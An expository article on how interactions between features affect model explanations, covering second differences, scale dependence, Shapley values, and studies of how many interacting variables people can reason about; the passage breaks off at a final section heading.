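# Interactions between features in model explanations and their effect on human understanding

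## What it means for parts of an explanation to interact

A machine-learning model takes in features, such as a person's age or the words of a review, and produces an output, such as a price or a verdict. The calculation is usually too large for anyone to follow, so researchers have developed methods that explain outputs in terms people can understand. These explanations are made up of parts, such as scores for how much each input feature mattered, named concepts that describe the output, or patterns of activity inside a neural network.

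Parts of an explanation interact when the effect of one depends on another. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the example of word pairs such as "not good" and "not bad" in film reviews, where no single score for "not" is right in both pairs. Anyone who explains a model with such interactions, or judges someone else's explanation of it, needs to know which parts depend on each other and whether a reader can combine them the way the model does.

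### Cognitive chunks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, thought that researchers were mostly judging explanations on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted experiments instead, and so they needed properties that an experimenter could vary. They named the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and listed five properties that might affect how useful an explanation is:

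- Form. A chunk might be a raw feature, a derived feature that means something to an expert ("neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases), or a prototype, meaning a whole example case.
- Number. A prototype can hold much more information than a feature, so people may not manage the two in similar quantities.
- Compositionality. Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time.
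- Monotonicity and other interactions between chunks.
- Uncertainty and stochasticity, or how well people understand measures of uncertainty and the workings of chance.

These were hypotheses, and the two authors called the list non-exhaustive. In the item on interactions, they only ask whether it matters if chunks combine linearly or nonlinearly, whether it matters if they combine monotonically, and whether some functions are more natural to people than others. The paper contains no experiment on whether interactions make explanations hard to understand, so it is not evidence that they do.

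Psychologists use the word "chunk" more narrowly. *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (2026) defines a chunk as a mental structure that stands for a collection of entities in a particular configuration, so a single feature would hardly qualify. Doshi-Velez and Kim come closer to this sense when they discuss how experience affects the way people group information. A clinician, for example, may group autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases. So the number of chunks in an explanation depends partly on who is reading it. An underwriter may see "smoker with high body mass" as one familiar type and already know what it costs, while a customer may have to combine two units, and people can combine only a few at once.

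### Main effects, interactions and order

Suppose a model predicts the yearly cost of insuring someone, in thousands, from two yes-or-no features. The numbers are invented.

| | Normal body mass | High body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 2 | 3 |
| Smoker | 5 | 14 |

Smoking alone adds 3 to the cost and high body mass alone adds 1. If the two effects added up, a smoker with high body mass would cost 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The model's output is 14, which is 8 more. This difference of 8 is called the second difference. It is the output with both factors, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither, or 14 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 8. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, reach the same formula by subtracting the separate effects of two exposures from their joint effect. Equivalently, smoking adds 3 at normal body mass and 11 at high body mass, and 11 − 3 = 8. When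 the second difference is zero, the two features do not interact. When it is positive, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, and when it is negative, the joint effect is less than that sum.

The calculation needs all four outputs. An investigator who starts from a healthy non-smoker and changes only one thing at a time never sees the output of 14, because it requires changing both. According to Tsang and colleagues' survey, Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s, writing about farm experiments, that only a design covering every combination of factors gives any information about interactions.

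Writing *s* for smoking and *b* for high body mass, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the model is

cost = 2 + 3*s* + *b* + 8*sb*.

The terms 3*s* and *b* are main effects, the parts of each feature's effect that do not depend on the other feature. The term 8*sb* is the interaction. An additive explanation has no such term. It gives each unit a contribution and treats the output as their sum, so its second difference is always zero. It can match any three cells of the table but must then miss the fourth. Some methods, including the Shapley value, divide the 8 between the two features, which gets the 14 right but makes other cells wrong.

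Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that one can move amounts freely between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction. The formula above measures everything from the healthy non-smoker. If we measure instead from the average of the four cells, which is 6, smoking moves the cost 3.5 up or down, body mass moves it 2.5, and the interaction moves it 2. The prediction for the smoker with high body mass is still 6 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 2 = 14. The gap between smokers and non-smokers attributed to smoking's main effect has gone from 3 to 7, though the model is the same and the second difference is still 8. Lengerich and colleagues choose among these versions by letting main effects absorb all the variation they can, weighted by how common each combination is in the data, and calling whatever remains the "pure"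 interaction. Other conventions are possible, and a reader who doesn't know which one was used cannot tell what a reported main effect means.

The order of an interaction is the number of units that must be considered together, two for a pair and three for a triple. Under the usual formal definition, given by Tsang and colleagues, a group of features interacts if the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. Features can interact without being multiplied together, as in sin(*x* + *y*). If three features interact as a triple, every pair among them also interacts, but all three pairs can interact without forming a triple, as in *xy* + *yz* + *xz*. Checking a pair while the third feature stays fixed can miss an interaction. In the product *xyz*, for example, *x* and *y* appear additive when *z* is zero.

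Three familiar logical operations show how different interactions can look. Here 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no".

| AND | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 1 |

| OR | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

| Exclusive-or | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second differences are 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive-or. Lengerich and colleagues show that AND and OR each consist of two identical main effects plus the exclusive-or pattern at quarter strength, with opposite signs in the two cases. Only exclusive-or is pure interaction. In it, neither A nor B has any effect on average, so a method that scores them separately could easily rate both as useless.

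### Monotone combinations and reversals

A function is monotone increasing in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else held fixed, never lowers the output. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, which Doshi-Velez and Kim cite on this point, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) treat monotonicity as a practical aid to understanding. Their example is a used car, whose estimated value should never rise because it has been driven further.

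A monotone model can still have interactions. The insurance model is monotone in both features, since each factor raises the cost whether or not the other is present, and it still has a second difference of 8. AND and OR are monotone as well. Gupta and colleagues show that a model of the form *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + *a*₃*xy*, with both inputs between 0 and 1, is monotone exactly when *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁ + *a*₃ and *a*₂ + *a*₃ are all positive (or zero, if flat stretches are allowed). In the insurance model these are 3, 1, 11 and 9. With the same *a*₁ and *a*₂, the interaction term *a*₃ could be any positive number, or even slightly negative, and the model would still be monotone.

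If the bottom-right cell were 4 instead of 14, high body mass would still add 1 to a non-smoker's cost, but it would take 1 off a smoker's. Statisticians call an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect a crossover or qualitative interaction. A reader who had learned only that high body mass raises the cost would misjudge the amount in the original table, but in this one would also get the direction wrong for smokers. VanderWeele and Knol describe a trial of two breast cancer therapies in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels more often stayed disease-free on the therapy without tamoxifen, while every other group did better on the therapy that included it. A doctor who knew only the average effect would give the first group the wrong treatment.

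### Dependence on the output scale

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. For example, a model might predict a risk of 1 per cent with neither factor, 2 per cent with the first, 3 per cent with the second and 6 per cent with both. On the percentage scale, the interaction (the second difference) is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 percentage points. But the first factor doubles the risk, the second triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the interaction is therefore log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0.

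The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol report lung cancer risks of 0.11 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 for asbestos alone, 0.95 for smoking alone and 4.50 for both. On the additive scale the interaction is positive, with a second difference of almost 3 percentage points. On the multiplicative scale it is negative, because the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 of the product of the separate risk ratios. They also note that if both factors affect the outcome and don't interact on one of these scales, they must interact on the other. Saying that two features interact therefore gives little information unless the scale is specified.

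This matters for explaining classifiers because many of them add up a score in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of "yes") and then convert it into a probability. Features can be additive in the score but interact in the probability, so one analyst may report no interaction and another a large one, and both will have described the same model correctly. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company whose mentoring programme reduces resignations. The programme works better for remote staff when measured in log-odds, but better for on-site staff when measured in probabilities, cutting their chance of quitting by 13.9 percentage points against 3.4 for remote staff. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision, and that a company that wants to keep as many people as possible should look at probabilities. That seems right for model explanations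 too, so someone setting insurance prices might measure interactions in money.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it vanish. Their paper builds on a 1978 article by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. The insurance interaction is removable. Taking logarithms does not remove it, but relabelling 2, 3, 5 and 14 as 0, 1, 3 and 4 keeps their order and brings the second difference to zero. The crossover version cannot be removed, because any order-preserving scale must keep 3 above 2 and 4 below 5, so high body mass still raises the cost for one group and lowers it for the other.

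In AND and OR, one factor has no effect at one level of the other, so strictly speaking, no rescaling that keeps 0 and 1 distinct can remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues still label such cases "borderline" because real measurements can rarely establish that an effect is exactly zero. With a model, we can check this by computing the outputs, but a yes-or-no output may still hide an additive score. For example, a model that gives one point per factor and answers "yes" at two points behaves exactly like AND.

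### Interaction in the model and correlation in the data

Interaction is different from correlation, though people often confuse them. The four outputs in the table, and therefore the second difference, are the same whether or not smoking and high body mass tend to go together among an insurer's customers.

Interactions between features are easy to confuse with dependencies in the data when one looks only at how well the features predict. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices as an example. Longitude and latitude interact: each predicts little separately, but they predict a great deal together because they fix the location. Distance from the ocean is useful alone but redundant once the coordinates are known, because it depends on them. The effects of interaction and dependence on prediction can also cancel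 out. In a case the paper constructs, two features have a strong interaction and a correlation of 0.5, yet each alone explains half of the variation in the outcome and both together explain all of it. Two independent features with purely additive effects give the same figures.

Correlation also affects how reliable a measured interaction is. If hardly any customers both smoke and have high body mass, the model's 14 rests on very little data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models (2020)* warns that methods which alter inputs will query the model in such sparse regions, and that the problem is worse when the model relies on interactions. In an extreme case, correlation can even reverse the sign of the measured interaction. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection (2022)* takes the function *xy*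 with data in which *x* always equals *y*. Each feature alone then predicts the output perfectly, so a standard decomposition credits each with all of *xy* and reports an interaction of −*xy* to correct the total, although the true interaction is *xy*.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers can test whether someone has understood an explanation by asking them to predict the model's behavior. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, define two such tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed both tests, but in their version of the second test, the person had to say what change would produce a desired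 output. Hase and Bansal found it more practical to supply the changed input.

Some explanations display the model's predicted probability, so a person could pass a forward test by reading off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore test people on different cases from the ones explained. They also measure accuracy before and after people see explanations, and they balance cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, so that knowing the true answer is not enough to pass.

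A test of understanding can miss an interaction if few of its cases combine the interacting features. Suppose a person learns that the base cost is 2, that smoking adds 3 and that high body mass adds 1. Adding these up gives the correct output for three of the four kinds of customer, but for smokers with high body mass it gives 6, and the model's output is 14. On a forward test with few of these smokers, the person will seem to understand the model. A counterfactual question that starts from a smoker at 5 and switches body mass to high exposes the error.

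Some recent studies test explanations on language models instead of people, or alongside them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* uses both human participants and language models as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use only language models, asking one to guess how another will answer a second question about the same passage. Pointing to the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points across three models, while pointing to the most influential words changed it by at most about a point in either direction. This is evidence about the form of chunks, but only for machine readers, and a sentence also contains more information than a word. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped even more. One model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when predicting that model, and by 18 points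 on average when predicting the others. Much of that gain must therefore have come from information about the passage, which would help predict almost any competent model.

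## How many interacting variables people can reason about

To predict a model's output from an explanation, people have to combine the explanation's parts in their heads. Designers often estimate how much people can combine using two proposed limits on memory. George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks in immediate memory, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) uses both numbers to argue that chat interfaces are poorly suited to data analysis, because every filter, chart and intermediate finding takes up some of the same limited memory.

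Miller and Cowan counted items, but an interaction is a relation between items. Four additive scores and one four-way interaction both involve four features. A reader can add the scores one at a time, keeping only a running total, but can't work out what any feature in the interaction does without knowing the other three.

### Relational complexity

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed counting related variables instead of items. The relational complexity of a task is the number of variables that a person must consider together in its hardest step, using the easiest strategy. A long task, such as counting the peas in a box, can have low relational complexity. They illustrate rising complexity with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money you have, you relate two variables, money and restaurant.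 If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, you relate three. If hunger also makes you spend freely, but only when you aren't really poor, you relate four.

Variables that appear together don't always need to be considered together. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. You can split these facts into two lists, one of who plays what and one of where each game is played, and then rebuild the facts from the lists. But if Mark also plays soccer at the school, the lists would imply that John does too, which isn't among the facts, so person, game and place have to be considered together. Tsang and colleagues' formal definition of an interaction uses the same idea.

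Halford and colleagues estimated from studies of memory and visual scanning that people can relate about four variables at once, though they expected the limit to be soft. They counted the outcome as one of the four, so the limit allows a three-way interaction. They had also asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to reading statistical interactions, to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

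Cowan and Halford both arrived at a limit of four, and Cowan thought that storage limits explain processing limits. Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2001) disagreed in *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits*, and replied that Cowan had documented a limit without explaining it. A word-list experiment in Oberauer (2019), *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, suggests that even memory for lists depends partly on relations. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely a word that had not been on it. They still knew the words but had lost track of where each one belonged. Someone reading an explanation might similarly remember that smoking, body mass and age all matter, but forget which combination is expensive.

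### The bar-graph experiment

*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) directly tested how many interacting variables people can reason about by asking them to interpret statistical interactions. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science with experience of this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic beside an incomplete verbal description, which participants completed by choosing the wording that matched the graph. Every variable had two values.

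One of the topics was cakes, and a description might begin with a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones. In a two-way interaction, this preference differs between chocolate and carrot cakes. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on something else, such as whether the cakes are iced. A four-way interaction adds another condition, and so on.

The arithmetic is easier to see if we add age to the insurance example. The numbers are again invented.

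| | Under 50, normal body mass | Under 50, high body mass | 50 or over, normal body mass | 50 or over, high body mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Smoker | 5 | 14 | 9 | 31 |

For customers under 50, the second difference is 8, as before. For older customers, it is 31 − 9 − 6 + 4 = 20. The three-way interaction is the difference between them, 12. A fourth factor would double the table to 16 outputs and require comparing two three-way interactions. A fifth would double it again to 32.

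More variables mean more bars and more text, which could make a problem harder by themselves. To control for this, Halford and colleagues compared two two-way problems with one three-way problem, with 8 bars in total on each side, and two three-way problems with one four-way problem. They also kept the amount of text about equal, but participants had to consider more of it at once in the higher-order problem.

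Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the study, reports that their confidence fell too and quotes comments such as "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

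The later estimate of four variables allows one more factor than the 1998 estimate, which counted the outcome as one of the four. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford explains the count by starting with the difference in height between two bars, then adding a relation to it for each further factor. Anyone who quotes "four variables" as a limit for explanations should therefore say whether the four include the model's output.

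### Why chunking does not remove the limit

People often get around memory limits by chunking. The letters c, a and t are three items, but they become one when someone reads them as "cat". This works for lists because people only need to recite the items later. To understand an interaction, they need the relation between the items, and Halford and colleagues argued in 1998 that people can't see that relation while the items are chunked. Their example is velocity, or distance divided by time. A driver can treat the 60 on a speedometer as a single quantity, but to work out what happens to velocity when the distance grows and the time shrinks, the driver has to consider all three variables again.

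Similarly, an underwriter who treats "smoker with high body mass" as one type could pass a forward simulation test on such customers. But to predict what one of them would pay after giving up smoking, the underwriter would have to consider smoking and body mass separately again. Chunking should therefore help less with counterfactual simulation than with forward simulation, although the bar-graph experiment did not test this.

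Experience extends what people can handle. Physicists define acceleration from velocities and time, then force from mass and acceleration, and so reach complicated ideas without relating more than four variables at any step. Halford and colleagues note that researchers who want to measure the limit have to use unfamiliar structures, for which people have not yet learned chunks, so the bar graphs used fictitious data.

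People can also get around the limit by segmentation, which means splitting the task into smaller steps. This takes a strategy, which can be hard to devise for a structure they do not yet understand. If they can neither chunk nor segment, Halford and colleagues expect them to fall back on a simpler version of the problem, much like a researcher who runs a three-factor experiment but analyses only two factors at a time. In the insurance table, a reader who knew every main effect and pairwise interaction but missed the three-way interaction would get seven of the eight costs right, but would expect 19 for the older smoker with high body mass, when the model's output is 31. Such a reader may not feel confused, which makes the mistake harder to catch than the breakdowns that participants described.

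### A later run of the task, and some disputes

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the task to 86 non-expert college students, who rated their prior knowledge of interactions at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. After worked examples and practice problems with feedback, each student solved two problems of each kind, choosing among four options. The percentages below are based on how many students got both, one or neither right.

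| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

The first two rows had similar amounts of text and numbers of bars, and so did the last two. In both comparisons the higher-order problem was harder and slower, as in 2005. Going from one three-way interaction to two took longer but cost no accuracy, whereas combining everything into a four-way interaction did. (The students had practised more by then, so the second and third rows are not strictly comparable.)

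Still, 72 per cent is far above the 25 per cent that guessing would produce, so many students could handle a four-way interaction with a little training. Du and Sun did not include five-way problems, so their study did not try to replicate the most striking result of 2005. They mainly wanted to know whether it would help students to warm up by completing analogies such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to food". Completing analogies, rather than only judging them, cut the average time on four-way problems from 70 to 60 seconds but did not significantly change the number of correct answers.

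Other researchers accept that relational complexity matters but doubt that it alone explains how demanding a task is. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* argues that a task can also be demanding because a person must keep unrelated pieces of knowledge in mind for later. If so, both the order of the interactions and the item counts of Miller and Cowan matter for explanations. The effect of extra complexity on accuracy also varies between tasks. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent across levels of complexity in a monitoring task, while an earlier experiment with Latin squares had found falls of 30 to 40 per cent. It would therefore be unwise to apply a percentage measured with cake graphs to explanations of a credit model.

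### Which combinations people learn easily

The bar-graph experiment varied only the number of interacting variables, but some patterns are easier than others even with the same number of variables. In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had people learn by trial and error to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three yes-or-no features, such as colour, shape and size. There are only six ways to form the groups, not counting those that differ only in labelling.

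| Type | What decides the group | Features needed | Shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 1 | 1 |
| II | Exclusive-or of two features | 2 | 4 |
| III | One feature decides which of the other two counts | 3 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of three features are present | 3 | 5 |
| V | One feature, reversed when both others are present | 3 | 6 |
| VI | Whether the number of features present is odd or even | 3 | 10 |

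Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. Type VI is a pure three-way interaction, in which knowing any two features doesn't help you predict the group.

More surprisingly, people learned Type II faster than Type IV. Type II is exclusive-or, a pure interaction between two features, while Type IV amounts to an additive score, with one point for each of three features and a cut-off at two points. Attending to a third feature seems to have slowed people more than the interaction did. This result is well known but does not always hold. Kurtz, Levering and colleagues (2013), in *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures*, found the advantage for Type II only under particular conditions, and Type IV was easier under some others. They also found signs that putting the rule into words plays a part.

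Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, proposed a single explanation for such differences. He tested 41 types of concept and concluded that a concept's difficulty is proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it. The formula can use only "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. Exclusive-or has length 4, because "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" mentions each feature twice.

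Formula length predicts difficulty well for the easiest and hardest types, but less well for those in between. Feldman gave Types III, IV and V a length of 6 each, which matched the order Shepard and colleagues had found. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, showed that some of the types have shorter formulas and that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order. Type III can be written as "C and not B, or neither C nor A", which is no longer than the exclusive-or formula for Type II, though people find Type III harder. Formula length also depends on the vocabulary, since a language with a word for exclusive-or would describe Type II with two mentions of variables instead of four.

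*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a similar idea for machine-learned theories, a "cognitive window" outside which a theory will not work as an explanation. The theory must be small enough for people to learn and take little enough mental effort to apply, and the second condition uses a measure of complexity based on description length. In Shepard and Feldman's experiments, people had to discover the pattern from examples, whereas an explanation can state it. Type VI takes many trials to discover, but the instruction to count the features and check whether the number is odd is easy to follow. Testing how well people use stated rules therefore requires experiments that give them the rules.

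Researchers have also studied numerical relationships in a similar way. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, asked people to continue curves and inferred the statistical assumptions that would produce the same continuations. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning*, found that people preferred continuations built from simple parts, such as a straight trend combined with a repeating wave. People also found such curves more predictable and remembered them better. These results support Doshi-Velez and Kim's suspicion that some functions are more natural to people than others. But the curves had a single input and so no interactions between features, which means the experiments give little guidance on which interactions would feel natural.

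### Setting a maximum order for explanations

These results give designers little evidence for a fixed limit, such as never showing an interaction between more than three features. The five-way result comes from 30 academics whose work involves reading statistics. The task also differed from most uses of an explanation, because participants had to describe a whole pattern among unfamiliar variables, whereas someone reading about an insurance quote usually wants to know about one customer. Ordinary readers may do worse than the academics did, and an experienced underwriter, who already has useful chunks, may do better.

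Readers can also reduce the order of an interaction themselves by holding a variable fixed, as statisticians routinely do. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Interpreting a four-way interaction* splits a four-way interaction by a variable whose values are left and right, then works out the three-way interaction on each side. LibreTexts' *More complicated designs* explains that if two three-way interactions differ, there is a four-way interaction. A customer aged 35 can ignore the right half of the insurance table, which leaves the familiar two-way interaction. Nothing is lost, because the customer's age does not vary between the cases of interest. This is consistent with Halford and colleagues' theory, in which people can drop a variable without loss when it has only one possible value.

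The number of tables grows quickly, though. With five yes-or-no features, fixing three leaves eight two-by-two tables. If each feature has ten levels, it leaves a thousand tables with a hundred cells each. A tool can pick out the right table for a given customer, so someone may still be able to check a single case even with a five-way interaction. But an auditor who wants to know how the model treats smokers in general has to compare the tables, and the original difficulty returns. Keeping the information in view does not solve this. Du and Sun left the text and graphs on the screen until the students had answered, and accuracy still fell on the four-way problems.

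A designer therefore has good reason not to ask readers to take in a four-way interaction in one step, and should expect most readers to fail at a five-way interaction unless the explanation breaks it into parts. The results do not justify forbidding such interactions in the model. They also do not justify leaving them out of the explanation to make it look simpler, because a reader would then make the same mistake as the one who expected a cost of 19 instead of 31. Even with three-way interactions, Du and Sun's students, who had training and no time limit, got about one in six problems wrong.

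## What separate feature scores leave out

Many explanations give each feature a single score and don't show interactions. These scores are often Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, on the same idea in 2017. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

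### Computing a Shapley value

The predicted cost is 14 for the smoker with high body mass and 2 for the healthy non-smoker, who serves as the baseline. We can get from 2 to 14 by adding the two features in either order.

| Order | Smoking adds | High body mass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| Body mass first | 14 − 3 = 11 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, so smoking gets 7 and body mass gets 5. Each score is the feature's main effect plus half of the interaction of 8, which is 3 + 4 for smoking and 1 + 4 for body mass.

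With more features the principle is the same. Write *v*(*S*) for the output when only the features in the set *S* are present. The score of feature *i*, out of *d* features, is the sum over every set *S* of the other features of

|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The bracket is what *i* adds to *S*, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The number of sets doubles with each new feature. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually works from a sample, although exact shortcuts exist for models made of decision trees.

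Shapley proved that only this rule meets four requirements. The scores must add up to the whole difference from the baseline. Two features that always contribute the same amount must get the same score. A feature that never changes the output must get zero. And if a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. The interaction term 8*sb* is zero unless both factors are present, so smoking and body mass are interchangeable within it, and the requirements give each of them 4.

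### Where adding the scores goes wrong

The scores for this customer are correct in that they add up to the output (2 + 7 + 5 = 14) and 7 is the average of what smoking adds over the two orders. But a reader may take "smoking: 7" to mean that smoking adds 7 to the cost, when in this model it adds either 3, at normal body mass, or 11, at high body mass.

The smoking score of 7 is too high for a smoker of normal body mass. A reader who applies it will predict 2 + 7 = 9, but the model's output is 5. The score is also too low to tell the original customer what giving up smoking would save, which is 11.

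SHAP computes scores separately for each customer. With the same baseline, the smoker of normal body mass would get 3 for smoking and 0 for body mass. Someone who saw both explanations could notice that smoking scored 7 in one and 3 in the other. In an additive model with a fixed baseline, the same value of a feature always gets the same score, so the difference shows that smoking interacts with another feature. It doesn't show which one, and most customers would see only one explanation, so they couldn't make the comparison.

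A score of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still matter to everyone. In the crossover version of the table, high body mass adds 1 for a non-smoker and subtracts 1 for a smoker, so it scores zero, just as a feature that never matters must.

The scores also depend on the baseline, and scores from different baselines are correct answers to different questions. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two inputs. If the baseline is zero for both, each input gets half the credit. If the first input already has its final value in the baseline, the second gets all the credit. In the insurance example, using the smoker of normal body mass as the baseline gives smoking 0 and body mass 9, while using the average of the four kinds of customer gives smoking 4.5 and body mass 3.5.

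Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, accept that interactions limit what anyone can conclude from SHAP scores. They want whoever provides an explanation to attach a card stating which conclusions it supports, because a doctor or a loan applicant cannot work that out from the scores. They add that if a model is complicated enough, its scores can be too unstable to be very informative even without interactions.

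### Four inputs and three effects

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes a way to describe how a feature depends on the others. It starts from four inputs, each combining the case to be explained with a background case from the training data. Here the case to be explained is the smoker with high body mass, the background case is the healthy non-smoker, and the feature of interest is smoking.

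| Input | In the example | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The case itself | Smoker, high body mass | 14 |
| The case with the feature replaced | Non-smoker, high body mass | 3 |
| The background case with the feature inserted | Smoker, normal body mass | 5 |
| The background case itself | Non-smoker, normal body mass | 2 |

The standalone effect is what smoking adds to the background case, 5 − 2 = 3. The in-context effect is what it adds to the case itself, 14 − 3 = 11. The interaction effect is the difference between them, 8, which is the second difference again. Oh also calculates the effect of all the remaining features without smoking, 3 − 2 = 1, which turns out to be essential later. (With two features and one background case, the Shapley value of 7 is simply the midpoint between 3 and 11.)

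Oh repeats this with 100 or 200 background cases and averages the results. When there are more than two features, the interaction effect is the second difference between one feature and all the others taken together. It therefore shows that a feature's effect depends on the other features, but not which ones. Identifying them takes a separate calculation for each pair.

### Six labels

Oh then compares the averaged effects and gives the feature one of six labels. The examples below again use a single background case, and some require changes to the insurance model.

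| Label | What it means | Effect alone | Effect in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Neither effect is large enough to matter | 0 | 0 |
| Standalone | The effect is about the same in both settings | 3 | 3 |
| Amplified | The other features strengthen the effect | 3 | 11 |
| Redundant | The effect shrinks because the other features already supply much of it | 3 | 0 |
| Gated | The effect shrinks and the other features do not supply it | 11 | 3 |
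| Reversed | The effect changes direction | 1 | −1 |

The amplified example is the one just calculated. For the redundant example, suppose either factor alone raises the cost to 5, and having both also gives a cost of 5. Smoking then adds 3 to the healthy non-smoker's cost but nothing to the cost of someone with high body mass. The gated example uses the original table, but the customer being explained is a smoker of normal body mass and the background case is a non-smoker with high body mass. Smoking would add 11 to the background case's cost but adds only 3 to this customer's. The reversed example is high body mass in the crossover table, where its Shapley value was zero.

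By default, Oh sets the threshold for what counts as large enough to matter at a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. A feature also counts as standalone if its two effects differ by no more than a tenth of the larger one. When the effect is weaker in context, the feature is redundant if the remaining features push the output in the same direction as it would alone and make up at least half of the lost effect. Otherwise it is gated. Oh resamples the background cases 300 times and reports the most frequent label with the share of samples that produced it, to show how stable the label is.

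### Why an interaction value cannot replace the label

Oh's counterexample shows that the size and sign of the interaction are not always enough. It compares an OR in which both inputs are on with an AND in which only the first is on. We assume that each input is on half the time, independently of the other, and average the output over both values of any unknown input.

| | OR, both on | AND, only the first on |
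|---|---|---|
| Both inputs known | 1 | 0 |
| Only the first known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the second known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First input's standalone effect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First input's in-context effect | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction effect | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the second input alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The second difference is −0.25 for both the OR (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75) and the AND (0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25). The first input's Shapley value is 0.125 in both cases, so neither its score nor its interaction value distinguishes the OR from the AND.

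The last row distinguishes the OR from the AND. Turning the first input off would change nothing in either case. In the OR, the first input is redundant because the second already produces a "yes", so the first would start to matter if the second went off. In the AND, the first input is gated because the second blocks a "yes", so the first would start to matter if the second came on. A person deciding what to change needs to know which case applies.

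### How well the labels work on models

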